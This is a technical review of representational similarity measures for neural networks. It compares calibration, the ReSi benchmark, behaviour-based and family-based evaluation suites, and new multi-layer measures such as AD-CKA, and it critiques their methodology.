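The Procrustes values come from a smaller set of 48 pairs, because repeating that calculation for every shuffle takes a lot of computation. Calibration removes much of the trend for the global measures and almost none of it for the neighbourhood measures. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not negligible, so "disappears" is too strong for those two measures. The corrected version of CKA shows no remaining trend.

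Calibration weakens the evidence that more capable models are more similar in their global geometry, but all 204 pairs remain more similar than chance under both kinds of measure.

The most extreme example is a version of CKA that responds almost only to the distances between very close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, which would normally suggest almost identical representations. After calibration they fell to about 0 and, for most pairs of models, were indistinguishable from chance.

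Unlike the other global measures, RSA scored near 0 at every width in simulations with unrelated representations. It does not stand out in ReSi's overall ranking, but its raw scores are easier to compare across models of different widths than those of CKA, which ranks highest in language.

The benefit of calibration would hardly show up in ReSi's results. In most settings all the models have the same width and process the same inputs, so their thresholds should be similar. Subtracting nearly the same number from every score barely changes their order. The layer test on convolutional networks is an exception, because width can change from one layer to the next.

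Calibration also has limits. Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable, which they may not be if they come in clusters, such as several frames from one video. A calibrated score has a meaningful zero, but Gröger and colleagues note that representational similarity has no true scale. For example, a calibrated CKA of 0.3 and a calibrated neighbour overlap of 0.3 do not represent the same amount of similarity, although both are above chance.

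## Suites built on other ground truths

ReSi only compares networks that share an architecture, but researchers often want to compare networks that don't, such as a convolutional network and a vision transformer, or a network and a brain. Three studies from one group at the University of California, San Diego, test measures on such comparisons. One uses the networks' behaviour as its ground truth, and the other two use the family each network belongs to. Yiqing Bo and Meenakshi Khosla co-wrote all three, and the two family studies use the same 35 networks, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

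### Behaviour across architectures

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues compared eight measures on 19 vision models. The models include convolutional networks, transformers, and untrained copies of four architectures. The team counted two late layers of each transformer as separate models.

The team trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and recorded its answers on held-out images from 20 datasets. Seventeen of these show everyday objects, mostly in altered form, such as silhouettes, sketches or noisy photographs. The other three require new tasks: recognising textures, flower species and faces. The team then compared every pair of models using nine behavioural metrics. Some correlate the probabilities that two models assign to the classes, some compare which classes the models confuse, and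 some compare which images the models get right.

The behavioural metrics correlate with one another at 0.85 on average, compared with 0.58 for the similarity measures. The team averaged the behavioural metrics into one table and correlated it with the table from each similarity measure. Orthogonal Procrustes had the highest correlation, at 0.70, followed by CKA at 0.66 and RSA at 0.53. Linear predictivity, which uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's, reached 0.30, and CCA only 0.22. An earlier version of the paper, with 17 datasets, gave values within 0.04 of these.

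These correlations are far higher than most in ReSi's output test, but the untrained models may account for much of the difference. Bo and colleagues also measured how well each measure separates trained from untrained models, using a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})/2}}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarities, "within" refers to pairs of trained models, and "between" refers to pairs of one trained and one untrained model. For example, if the means are 0.8 and 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.1, d′ is 2. Procrustes has a d′ of 3.73, while CCA has 0.57 and linear predictivity 0.55. The lowest d′ among the behavioural metrics is 1.68.

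A rough calculation shows how this can produce a high correlation. Suppose half the pairs are within and half are between, and inside each half a measure is unrelated to behaviour. The overall correlation is then

$$r=\frac{d'_1}{\sqrt{d_1'^2+4}}\times\frac{d'_2}{\sqrt{d_2'^2+4}}$$

where d′₁ belongs to the measure and d′₂ to the behavioural metric. With the weakest behavioural metric, Procrustes would get 0.57 and CCA 0.18. The reported correlations are 0.70 and 0.22, so the contrast between trained and untrained models could explain most of both. They therefore give little evidence that a measure tracks differences among trained networks, which is what ReSi's output test examines. Repeating the analysis without the untrained models would show how much remains. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on coarse distinctions and left finer ones, such as differences in initialisation,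 to future work.

Scoring measures by their correlation with behaviour also penalises a measure that correctly gives a low similarity score to two models that behave alike but have different representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found such cases to be common. Pairs of models with near-maximum representational similarity almost always had similar accuracy, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, behaviour has a clear implication for representational similarity only when it differs greatly, in which case at least one representational measure should also show a large difference. Bo and colleagues likewise do not expect a measure to reproduce behaviour exactly.

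The study provides some evidence about earlier layers, which most of ReSi's tests leave out. On the altered-object datasets, the team repeated the comparisons with layers 60%, 70% and 80% of the way through each network. For a given measure, the tables of similarity from these layers correlated at 0.86 on average with those from the last hidden layer. Tables from different measures at the same depth correlated at only 0.73. In these models, the choice of measure therefore affected the results more than the choice among later layers.

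### Separating model families

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether a measure gives a higher similarity score to two networks from the same family than to two from different families. A family is defined by architecture and by whether training used image labels. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. All 35 networks were trained on the same ImageNet images.

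| Family | Networks | Pairs within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet) | 14 | 91 |
| Supervised vision transformers | 4 | 6 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional, with ideas from transformers) | 4 | 6 |
| Swin (transformer, with ideas from convolutional networks) | 4 | 6 |
| Self-supervised convolutional networks | 4 | 6 |
| Self-supervised vision transformers | 5 | 10 |

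The first study tested four measures. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) kept the same networks and added CKA and two versions of CCA. Both studies used last-layer representations and computed d′ for pairs of families, where "within" here means within the same family.

The first study also reported the silhouette score and ROC-AUC. The silhouette score compares each network's average distance to its own family with its average distance to another family, and runs from −1 to 1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-family pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-family pair, so 0.5 is chance.

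| Measure | d′ (2025) | Silhouette (2025) | ROC-AUC (2025) | d′ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 | 3.95 |
| CKA | – | – | – | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | – | – | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | – | – | 1.02 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter alignment separates network families better. Soft matching only pairs units, and it divides a unit among several partners if the layers differ in size. Procrustes can also rotate the whole representation, and linear predictivity can apply any linear map. A looser map can fit networks from different families more closely, which narrows the gap between same-family and different-family pairs. RSA and CKA do not fit one representation to the other.

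There is strong evidence that linear predictivity separates these families less well than the other three measures in the first study. The advantage of soft matching over Procrustes is less certain, because their ROC-AUC values differ by less than 0.002.

The three scores also depend on different properties of the distances. If all same-family distances are 0.1 and all different-family distances are 0.3, the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 0.5 to every distance lowers it to 0.25, although the order of the distances and the gap between the two groups are unchanged. Some of RSA's large lead in silhouette score may therefore come from the scale of its distances. ROC-AUC depends only on order, as ReSi's scores do.

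Supervised convolutional networks account for 91 of the 125 same-family pairs. If the ROC curve pools all pairs, as its description suggests, the result depends mostly on whether these 14 networks resemble one another. Several are closely related, such as versions of VGG with and without batch normalisation. Pooling may also explain why RSA's ROC-AUC is only 0.926, when a d′ of 3.95 would correspond to 0.997 if similarities were normally distributed. A pooled curve applies the same cutoff to every family, and some families are probably more varied than others.

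### Brain regions and fused similarities

Wu and colleagues then applied five of the measures to brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Four people had viewed the same 1,000 images while scanners recorded activity in ten visual regions. A good measure should give a higher similarity score to the same region in two people than to different regions. They compared regions only across people, because the scans blur activity between regions of one brain and make them look more alike. They left out both versions of CCA, whose scores were too high because the regions contained so many voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) relative to the number of images.

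The results broadly matched those for networks, in that RSA, CKA and soft matching separated regions better than looser alignments did. The team also tested whether similarity falls with distance along the visual pathway, from the early area V1 to later ventral areas. RSA and CKA did best among the individual measures. This test resembles ReSi's layer test and makes a similar assumption.

The second study also combined the measures using Similarity Network Fusion, a method from genomics. The method turns each measure's table into a graph in which similar networks have strong links. It repeatedly updates each graph using two inputs, each network's links to its nearest neighbours and the average of the other measures' graphs. It then averages all the graphs. Two networks therefore end up strongly linked if they have similar neighbours under several measures.

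The fused similarity has a d′ of 12.42 for model families, compared with 3.95 for RSA. For brain regions, its d′ is 21.45, almost five times that of the best individual measure. A simple average of the measures did much worse on the networks.

These figures overstate the benefit of combining measures. Passing similarity through shared neighbours makes the members of a cluster more alike, which raises d′ even without new information. The simple average doesn't include this smoothing, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of smoothing and combining measures. Applying the same smoothing to RSA alone would be a better control. The fused similarity of two networks also depends on which other networks are in the collection, so unlike the measures in ReSi, it isn't a function of two representations alone. Wu and colleagues recommend the fused similarity for finding broad groups and the individual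 measures for explaining what the groups have in common.

### When different families converge

The family criterion assumes that networks from different families have different representations. If a convolutional network and a transformer represent images in nearly the same way, the criterion penalizes a measure for correctly rating them as similar. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion comes from human intuition and that "representational convergence may emerge even between models from different families."

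The behavioural study suggests this is a real problem. Bo and colleagues found that no behavioural metric separates convolutional networks from transformers with an average d′ above 0.61. The transformers were more accurate, but the two kinds of network made similar patterns of errors. Soft matching separates the architectures best, with a d′ of 1.61, but it is not among the three measures that correlate best with behaviour.

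The fused similarities also conflict with the families used to evaluate them. When Wu and colleagues clustered the networks by fused similarity, self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised networks of their own architecture. ConvNeXt and Swin networks clustered with transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If these similarities are real, some of the family boundaries are poor ground truth. However, the self-supervised clusters changed when the team used CIFAR images.

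A measure can also separate families just because their layers differ in width. Most of the convolutional networks in Bo and colleagues' study have 2,048 or 4,096 units in the layer compared, while the basic vision transformer has 768. A function that compared only these widths would separate the two well without using any activations. To check for this, Bo and colleagues randomly chose 768 units from every model and recomputed soft matching. The new similarities correlated at 0.997 with the old ones, so width is largely ruled out as the reason soft matching separates the families.

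The family criterion has no equivalent of the accuracy check that supports most of ReSi's training groups. A measure with a high d′ is useful for identifying how a network was built, but a low d′ may mean either that the measure is insensitive or that the networks are alike. Wu and colleagues leave both explanations open for linear predictivity and CCA.

### The rankings side by side

The next table compares the four measures that ReSi shares with the other suites. Brackets show each measure's rank among the four. The behaviour column gives the correlations from Bo and colleagues, and the family column gives d′ from the 2026 study. ReSi's scores are for ResNet18 on ImageNet100. Its training-group column averages AUPRC over the label, shortcut and augmentation tests.

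| Measure | Behaviour across architectures | ReSi: output difference (JSD) | Model families | ReSi: training groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 (2) | 0.30 (1) | 3.91 (2) | 0.97 (1) |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.70 (1) | 0.24 (2) | 2.96 (3) | 0.81 (4) |
| RSA | 0.53 (3) | 0.12 (4) | 3.95 (1) | 0.91 (3) |
| Linear regression | 0.30 (4) | 0.21 (3) | 2.09 (4) | 0.95 (2) |

The columns use different scales, so only the ranks are comparable. ReSi's two columns come from one architecture and one dataset, and a different architecture or dataset could give different results. CKA, for example, does worse over ReSi's vision settings as a whole than in these two columns.

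CKA is first or second in every column, and Procrustes does well in both comparisons with behaviour. The rankings differ most clearly on linear regression, which comes last for model families but second for ReSi's training groups. It probably separates the training groups well because a network trained on random labels has learned different information from one trained on correct labels, and no linear map can recover what is missing. Networks from different families all learned from the same images and may contain much the same information in a different arrangement. Linear regression ignores most of that arrangement, so it would score them as similar.

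This does not explain all of linear regression's poor results. Bo and colleagues found that trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones well, even though the two behave very differently. Because the reported scores average the predictions in both directions, linear regression could badly mislead anyone using it to judge whether two networks function alike.

ReSi's results also show that stricter alignment is not always better. The table gives AUPRC for three measures on ResNet18 with ImageNet100, ordered from strictest to loosest.

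| Measure | Label randomisation | Shortcut affinity | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation Procrustes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Linear regression | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Looser alignment does better here, apart from a difference of 0.01 in the shortcut test. Networks in the same ReSi group start from different seeds and may spread the same information across their units in different ways. Strict alignment counts this as a difference, so members of the same group look less alike. In the family studies, however, the properties of individual units may help identify an architecture. Whether strict alignment helps therefore seems to depend on whether a researcher wants to detect differences in how information is arranged among units.

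Results also differ for neighbourhood measures. Jaccard similarity leads ReSi's vision ranking, but mutual nearest neighbours was not among the three best measures in Bo and colleagues' study. The two family studies included no neighbourhood measure, so they provide no evidence either way.

### One name, several formulas

Some of these disagreements may come from the formulas, because the suites use the same names for different calculations.

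| Measure | ReSi | Behavioural study | Family study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares RSMs by Spearman correlation | Compares RSMs by Kendall correlation, another rank correlation | Compares RSMs by Pearson correlation |
| Procrustes | Distance left after the best rotation | One minus that distance | Average correlation of matching units after rotation |
| Linear regression | Share of total variance explained | Correlation on held-out inputs, averaged over both directions | Average correlation of each unit with its prediction on held-out inputs |

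ReSi and the behavioural study use versions of Procrustes that order pairs identically. The family study's version can order them differently because it weights all units equally, while ReSi's gives more weight to units with more variance. The formulas for linear regression differ in the same way, which may partly explain its fall from second to fourth place.

*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) collects about 100 measures from 14 software packages into a single Python library. The library uses 12 names for CKA alone to cover the versions in five code repositories.

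The versions differ in three parts. One is the kernel, the function that computes the similarity of two inputs within a network. Another is the estimator of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two RSMs, K and L, are related. CKA divides the HSIC of the two networks by the square root of the product of each network's HSIC with itself. The usual estimator for m inputs is

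$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KCLC)$$

where C is the matrix that centres the RSMs. An RSM's diagonal contains each input's similarity to itself. These entries are large in both networks even when the representations are unrelated, which raises the score. The unbiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and corrects for the averages of the remaining entries:

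$$\frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}-\frac{2}{m-2}\sum_{i}r_i s_i+\frac{r\,s}{(m-1)(m-2)}\right]$$

Here rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in K̃ and L̃, and r and s are the sums of all the entries in each.

Two unrelated random representations of 40 inputs, each with 20 units of equal variance, would have a CKA of about 0.33 under the usual estimator, by the rough formula for chance CKA, and close to 0 under the unbiased one.

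The final part is the scoring, where some researchers report CKA itself and others take its arccosine to obtain a proper distance. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) adds that Ding and colleagues used one minus CKA, and that another team used a local version restricted to nearest neighbours.

Taking the arccosine of a score or subtracting the score from one keeps the pairs in the same order once the sign is corrected, so neither changes a measure's rank in ReSi. But the arccosine changes the spacing between scores, so it can change d′ and the silhouette score. Changing the kernel or the HSIC estimator can also change the order of the pairs, and therefore a measure's rank in any of the suites.

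Cloos and colleagues tested their standard names for similarity measures on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets. Each pair consisted of random data and a copy with added noise, at ten noise levels. Implementations with the same standard name always gave the same score. When the kernel, the estimator or the scoring method was removed from the names, implementations with the same name could give different scores. No simple conversion, such as rescaling, turned one version's scores into another's.

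A shared name makes a result easier to reproduce, but the formula may still not suit the question. Cloos and colleagues expect new versions to appear, so they propose a procedure for revising the names rather than a fixed list. Before comparing rankings, benchmark developers could run each suite's code on the same pairs of matrices. If two implementations of RSA give different scores, their ranks may differ for reasons unrelated to the networks.

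### Tests proposed by ReSi's authors

Klabunde and colleagues describe ReSi as a foundation that others can extend, and one of several additions they suggest is a test with multimodal models, which process more than one kind of input, such as images and text. ReSi compares models only within a single domain, although researchers also use similarity measures to compare image models with language models. The three studies from San Diego also stay within one domain, since all their networks process images. Gröger and colleagues do compare vision models with language models, but they have no independent ground truth for which pairs should be more similar.

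Another proposal uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a colour or a topic. Two models that share more features should then have more similar representations.

Deciding when two models share a feature is difficult. Matching features by correlating their activations is itself a kind of similarity measure, close to the ones in ReSi that match units by correlation, so those measures could do well simply because they resemble the method that produced the ground truth. Matching features by their effects on the models' outputs would make the test more independent.

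Klabunde and colleagues also suggest comparing which parts of the input two models rely on, using methods that explain individual predictions. For example, two image classifiers could count as similar if both depend on an animal's head rather than the background. They note that this works only if the explanations accurately reflect what the models do. ReSi's shortcut test avoids that problem because the experimenters insert the clue themselves.

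## How new measures score on existing suites

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) used ReSi's public models to test new measures that compare several layers of each network at once. They report the best results so far on several of ReSi's tests and on the two hardest language tasks of Ding and colleagues. But their appendix results are much weaker than those in their main table, and they do not explain how they chose the layers.

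### An RSM as a random walk

Khandait and Gerken start by turning an RSM into a table of probabilities. They centre the RSM so that every row and column sums to zero, shrink or stretch it so that no entry lies below −1/N, and add 1/N to every entry. For an RSM S of N inputs,

$$P(S)=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+\alpha\,HSH,\qquad \alpha=\min_{(HSH)_{ij}\neq0}\frac{1}{N\,|(HSH)_{ij}|}$$

where H is the matrix that does the centring. No entry of P is negative and each row sums to 1, so row i can serve as the probabilities of jumping from input i to each of the inputs.

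Take three inputs at positions −1, 0 and 1, with dot products as similarities.

| From | To −1 | To 0 | To 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Replacing each RSM with its table leaves CKA unchanged, because CKA's centring removes the added 1/N and CKA's denominator cancels α. The same holds for distance correlation and any other measure that centres its RSMs and does not depend on their scale.

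Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities after two jumps. In the example, the chance of going from −1 to 1 rises from 0 to 1/9, because the walk can now pass through the middle input. The "multi-scale" versions of CKA and distance correlation compare Pᵗ, the table of probabilities after t jumps, instead of P.

The random walk sounds like a way to follow chains of close neighbours, but the algebra gives a simpler description. The uniform part of the table and the centred RSM multiply to zero, so

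$$P^{t}=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+\alpha^{t}(HSH)^{t}$$

Multi-scale CKA is therefore ordinary CKA applied to powers of the centred RSMs. This gives even more weight to the directions with the most variance, which already dominate CKA. In the earlier example, where one representation has singular values 10, 3 and 3 and the other has 10, 3 and 1, CKA is 0.997 with one step and 0.99997 with two.

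The walk also doesn't stay close to its starting point. No jump has a probability above 2/N, so with thousands of inputs each jump is nearly uniform. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge this. The multi-scale scores they report on ReSi are also blends that give the plain measure two thirds of the weight, so they should resemble the plain measure's scores.

### Multiplying the layers of a network

The second idea comes from alternating diffusion, a method that combines recordings of the same events. Suppose a camera and a microphone record the same scenes, each with its own noise. Multiplying their probability tables gives a walk that jumps between scenes using the camera's probabilities first and then the microphone's. Two scenes are strongly linked only if some third scene is close to the first in one recording and to the second in the other. Links caused by noise in one recording tend to weaken.

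Khandait and Gerken treat the layers of a network as such recordings. For layers with RSMs S₁ to Sₙ, they multiply the tables into one,

$$F=P(S_n)\,P(S_{n-1})\cdots P(S_1)$$

and define the alternating-diffusion version of CKA (AD-CKA) for two networks with fused tables F and F′ as

$$\text{AD-CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(F,F')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(F,F)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(F',F')}}$$

With a single layer per network, this is ordinary CKA. AD-DistCorr applies the same idea to distance correlation.

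The theory behind alternating diffusion assumes that the noise in two recordings is independent given their shared content. A network's layers violate this assumption because each is computed from the one before. Khandait and Gerken call the assumption an idealisation and use layers that are spaced apart for some tests.

The fused table is again a uniform part plus a product, this time of the centred RSMs. If the layers share their main directions, the strengths of those directions multiply, so a pattern half as strong as the leading one in each of five layers is 1/32 as strong in the product. Long products therefore lose most of their detail. In practice they approach the uniform table until rounding errors dominate, so Khandait and Gerken limit the product to eight layers.

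### Scores on ReSi

The main results table covers BERT and SmolLM2 on the sentiment dataset SST2. In the accuracy test, AD-CKA has a correlation of 0.58 for SmolLM2 and 0.43 for BERT, while CKA has −0.06 for BERT. In the output test (JSD), AD-DistCorr reaches 0.74 for SmolLM2. The appendix adds ALBERT and the second language dataset, MNLI.

| Setting | Accuracy: CKA | Accuracy: AD-CKA | Output: distance correlation | Output: AD-DistCorr |
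|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| ALBERT, SST2 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| SmolLM2, SST2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.34 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Over all six settings, the new measures' average score is about half that of the plain ones. AD-CKA beats CKA in two settings and AD-DistCorr beats distance correlation in one, and all three wins are in the main table. Some of the margins by which the new measures beat ReSi's other measures are also small. For SmolLM2, the Procrustes size-and-shape distance has a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy difference, 0.01 below AD-CKA.

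All the image results are on ImageNet100. In the accuracy test, multi-scale CKA has the highest correlation for ResNet18 (0.38, compared with 0.36 for CKA) and ResNet101 (0.18, compared with 0.16). AD-DistCorr beats all 24 of ReSi's measures for VGG11 (0.32) and VGG19 (0.19). The main table leaves out ResNet34 and both vision transformers, where other measures do better. Averaged over all seven networks, the correlation is 0.03 for AD-DistCorr and 0.01 for CKA, so neither tracks accuracy.

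No new measure has the highest correlation with JSD for any of the seven vision networks. AD-DistCorr's correlation averages 0.09, compared with 0.21 for Jaccard similarity. The claim that the new measures perform best on output difference in vision depends instead on the results for disagreement, where a new measure ranks first for ResNet18 and ResNet101.

Khandait and Gerken describe their graph results as mixed. They report the accuracy test for nine of the ten settings, and no new measure ranks first in any of those nine. AD-DistCorr improves on distance correlation for GCN on Flickr (0.51 against 0.41) but does much worse for GraphSAGE on the same dataset (0.14 against 0.42).

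AD-CKA also has some published results for the group tests. Its AUPRC is 0.95 in the label test with GraphSAGE on Flickr, higher than that of every measure in ReSi, but only 0.66 in the augmentation test with ResNet18, where CKA has 0.90. There are no results for the layer test, which cannot be run on AD-CKA in its present form because it merges the layers.

The scores for the shortcut test with BERT on SST2 look unreliable. All the new measures score between 0.96 and 1.00, while ReSi's 24 measures score between 0.27 and 0.64. Multi-scale CKA gets 1.00 even though two thirds of it is plain CKA, which gets 0.38. An existing version of CKA with a different kernel, which was not among ReSi's 24, also gets 1.00. The scores for the 24 measures match ReSi's published values, so Khandait and Gerken probably copied them and calculated only the others. A difference between the two calculations, such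 as in the models or the choice of token, would explain the gap better than the new formulas do.

### How much the choice of layers matters

ReSi's measures use the last hidden layer in these tests. Khandait and Gerken use a different selection of layers for almost every architecture, and change it between tests.

| Architecture | Layers for the accuracy test | Layers for the output test |
|---|---|---|
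| BERT, ALBERT | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 11, 12 |
| SmolLM2 | 17, 21, 24 | 21, 22, 23, 24 |
| ResNet18 | 1, 4, 7, 9 | 8, 9 |
| ResNet34 | 11, 14, 17 | 15, 16, 17 |
| ResNet101 | 0, 5, 11, 17, 23, 28, 34 | 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 |
| VGG11 | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 8 |

They conclude that layers from across the network work best for accuracy and the deepest layers work best for output difference. They must have compared different selections of layers on the tests themselves to conclude this, but they give no rule for the selection and mention no held-out models or data. SmolLM2's three layers all come from its last third, so "across the network" does not describe every choice.

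Trying several selections of layers and keeping the best one raises the score even if none of them is good. If ten unrelated selections all had a true correlation of zero, the highest measured correlation among them would still average about 0.23 over 45 independent pairs. Real selections share layers, which reduces this effect, but BERT alone offers more than 7,000 combinations of up to eight layers. ReSi's pairs are also not independent, which makes high scores by chance more common. Choosing the best of several new measures for each architecture inflates the score further.

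The appendix allows a partial check for tuning. SST2 and MNLI use the same layers, so if the team chose them on SST2, MNLI served as new data. On MNLI, AD-CKA does worse than plain CKA for all three language models. ALBERT also uses the same layers as BERT, but BERT's improvement on SST2 does not carry over to it. Tuning to a few settings would produce this pattern, but so would a real effect specific to those settings.

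Khandait and Gerken consider it fair to compare their multi-layer measures with single-layer ones, because the comparison tests whether extra layers help. It does not test whether any improvement comes from alternating diffusion. A simple control would join the columns of the selected layers into one wide matrix and apply ordinary CKA. If similarity is measured with dot products, the wide matrix's RSM is the sum of the layers' RSMs, so the control would differ from AD-CKA mainly in adding the layers' matrices instead of multiplying them.

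### Scores on out-of-distribution tasks

The results on Ding and colleagues' hardest tasks are more convincing because AD-CKA uses all eight layers of the smaller BERT models, so there is no choice of layers to tune. The published table appears to have its column headings swapped. The first column for each task is labelled Kendall's τ, but its values for the three older measures are the Spearman correlations that Ding and colleagues reported. With the headings corrected, the Spearman correlations are as follows.

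| Measure | Antonyms | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| CKA | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| PWCCA | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| AD-CKA | 0.41 | 0.20 |

AD-CKA is clearly ahead on antonyms. But the older measures' values are averages of eight correlations, one per layer, while AD-CKA combines the layers first and has a single correlation. Combining noisy scores before correlating them usually helps, whatever the method. If k layers each have a correlation c with the target, and the scores from any two layers have a correlation r with each other, the average of the standardised scores has a correlation of

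$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With eight layers and c = 0.23, this is 0.31 if r = 0.5 and 0.42 if r = 0.2, and the second value is slightly more than AD-CKA achieves. Averaging plain CKA over the layers of each pair of models before computing the correlation would show how much of the gain comes from alternating diffusion.

### New measures with their own tests

Other researchers still design their own tests for the measures they propose. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, introduced two measures that compare only the order of distances. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets for which both networks agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the share of quadruplets for which they agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D. The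 paper's main experiments do not include ReSi, so it is not known how the indices would rank there.

TSI agrees with CKA on both toy examples from the beginning. In the first, CKA is 0.998, Jaccard similarity is 0.67, and TSI is 58/60, or 0.97. In the second, where the groups swap places, CKA is 0.02, Jaccard similarity is 1, and TSI is 32/60, or 0.53, which is close to the score of about 0.5 for unrelated representations. TSI is mainly a global measure because most triplets include inputs from more than one group.

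QSI is close to an existing form of RSA, the Kendall correlation between two networks' tables of distances. Soares and colleagues prove that for N inputs, a weighted average of QSI and the other index equals a rescaled version of this correlation. QSI's weight is (N − 3)/(N + 1), or 99.6% with 1,000 inputs, so QSI would probably rank close to this form of RSA on ReSi.

ReSi barely tests the advantages that Soares and colleagues demonstrate. The chance score stays near 0.5 regardless of the number of inputs or units. When they moved 2% of 1,000 points far away, CKA fell almost to zero but TSI stayed at about 0.94. They also compared image and text representations in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Both indices rose with the model's accuracy, whereas CKA fell between the medium and large models, which differ in width. With only three models, a random measure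 would put them in the right order one time in six.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) uses the older test of matching layers across networks. It compares a new measure with CKA on 45 pairs of models and 1,024 images, and states that the measures used the same images and models but different amounts of computation. It also reports how the new measure's accuracy changes with its settings, which shows whether the result depends on one favourable choice.

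### What a fair entry would need

People who propose a new measure should fix its settings, including the choice of layers, before looking at the scores. If they have to tune it, they can choose the layers on SST2 and report the results on MNLI, or tune on some architectures and report the results on the others. Even then, the results become less reliable as more people tune measures on the same public models. Training ten more models with new seeds would provide fresh data, and ReSi's public code makes this feasible for the smaller networks.

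Older measures should have access to the same layers as a new one and run in the same code on the same models. For example, rerunning CKA in the BERT shortcut test would show whether its published score of 0.38 is comparable with the new scores near 1. The comparison should also include the new measure's rank in every setting it can handle, because reporting only selected settings can make a measure look better than it is.

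The uncertainty estimate has to account for the search for good layers. The calibration of Gröger and colleagues does this, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. For ReSi's accuracy test, one would randomly reassign the models' accuracies many times, choose the best layers again each time, and record the highest correlation. The 0.43 for BERT would count as evidence only if it exceeded nearly all of these correlations. To test whether AD-CKA is better than CKA, one could leave out each model in turn and check whether the gain depends on any one of them.
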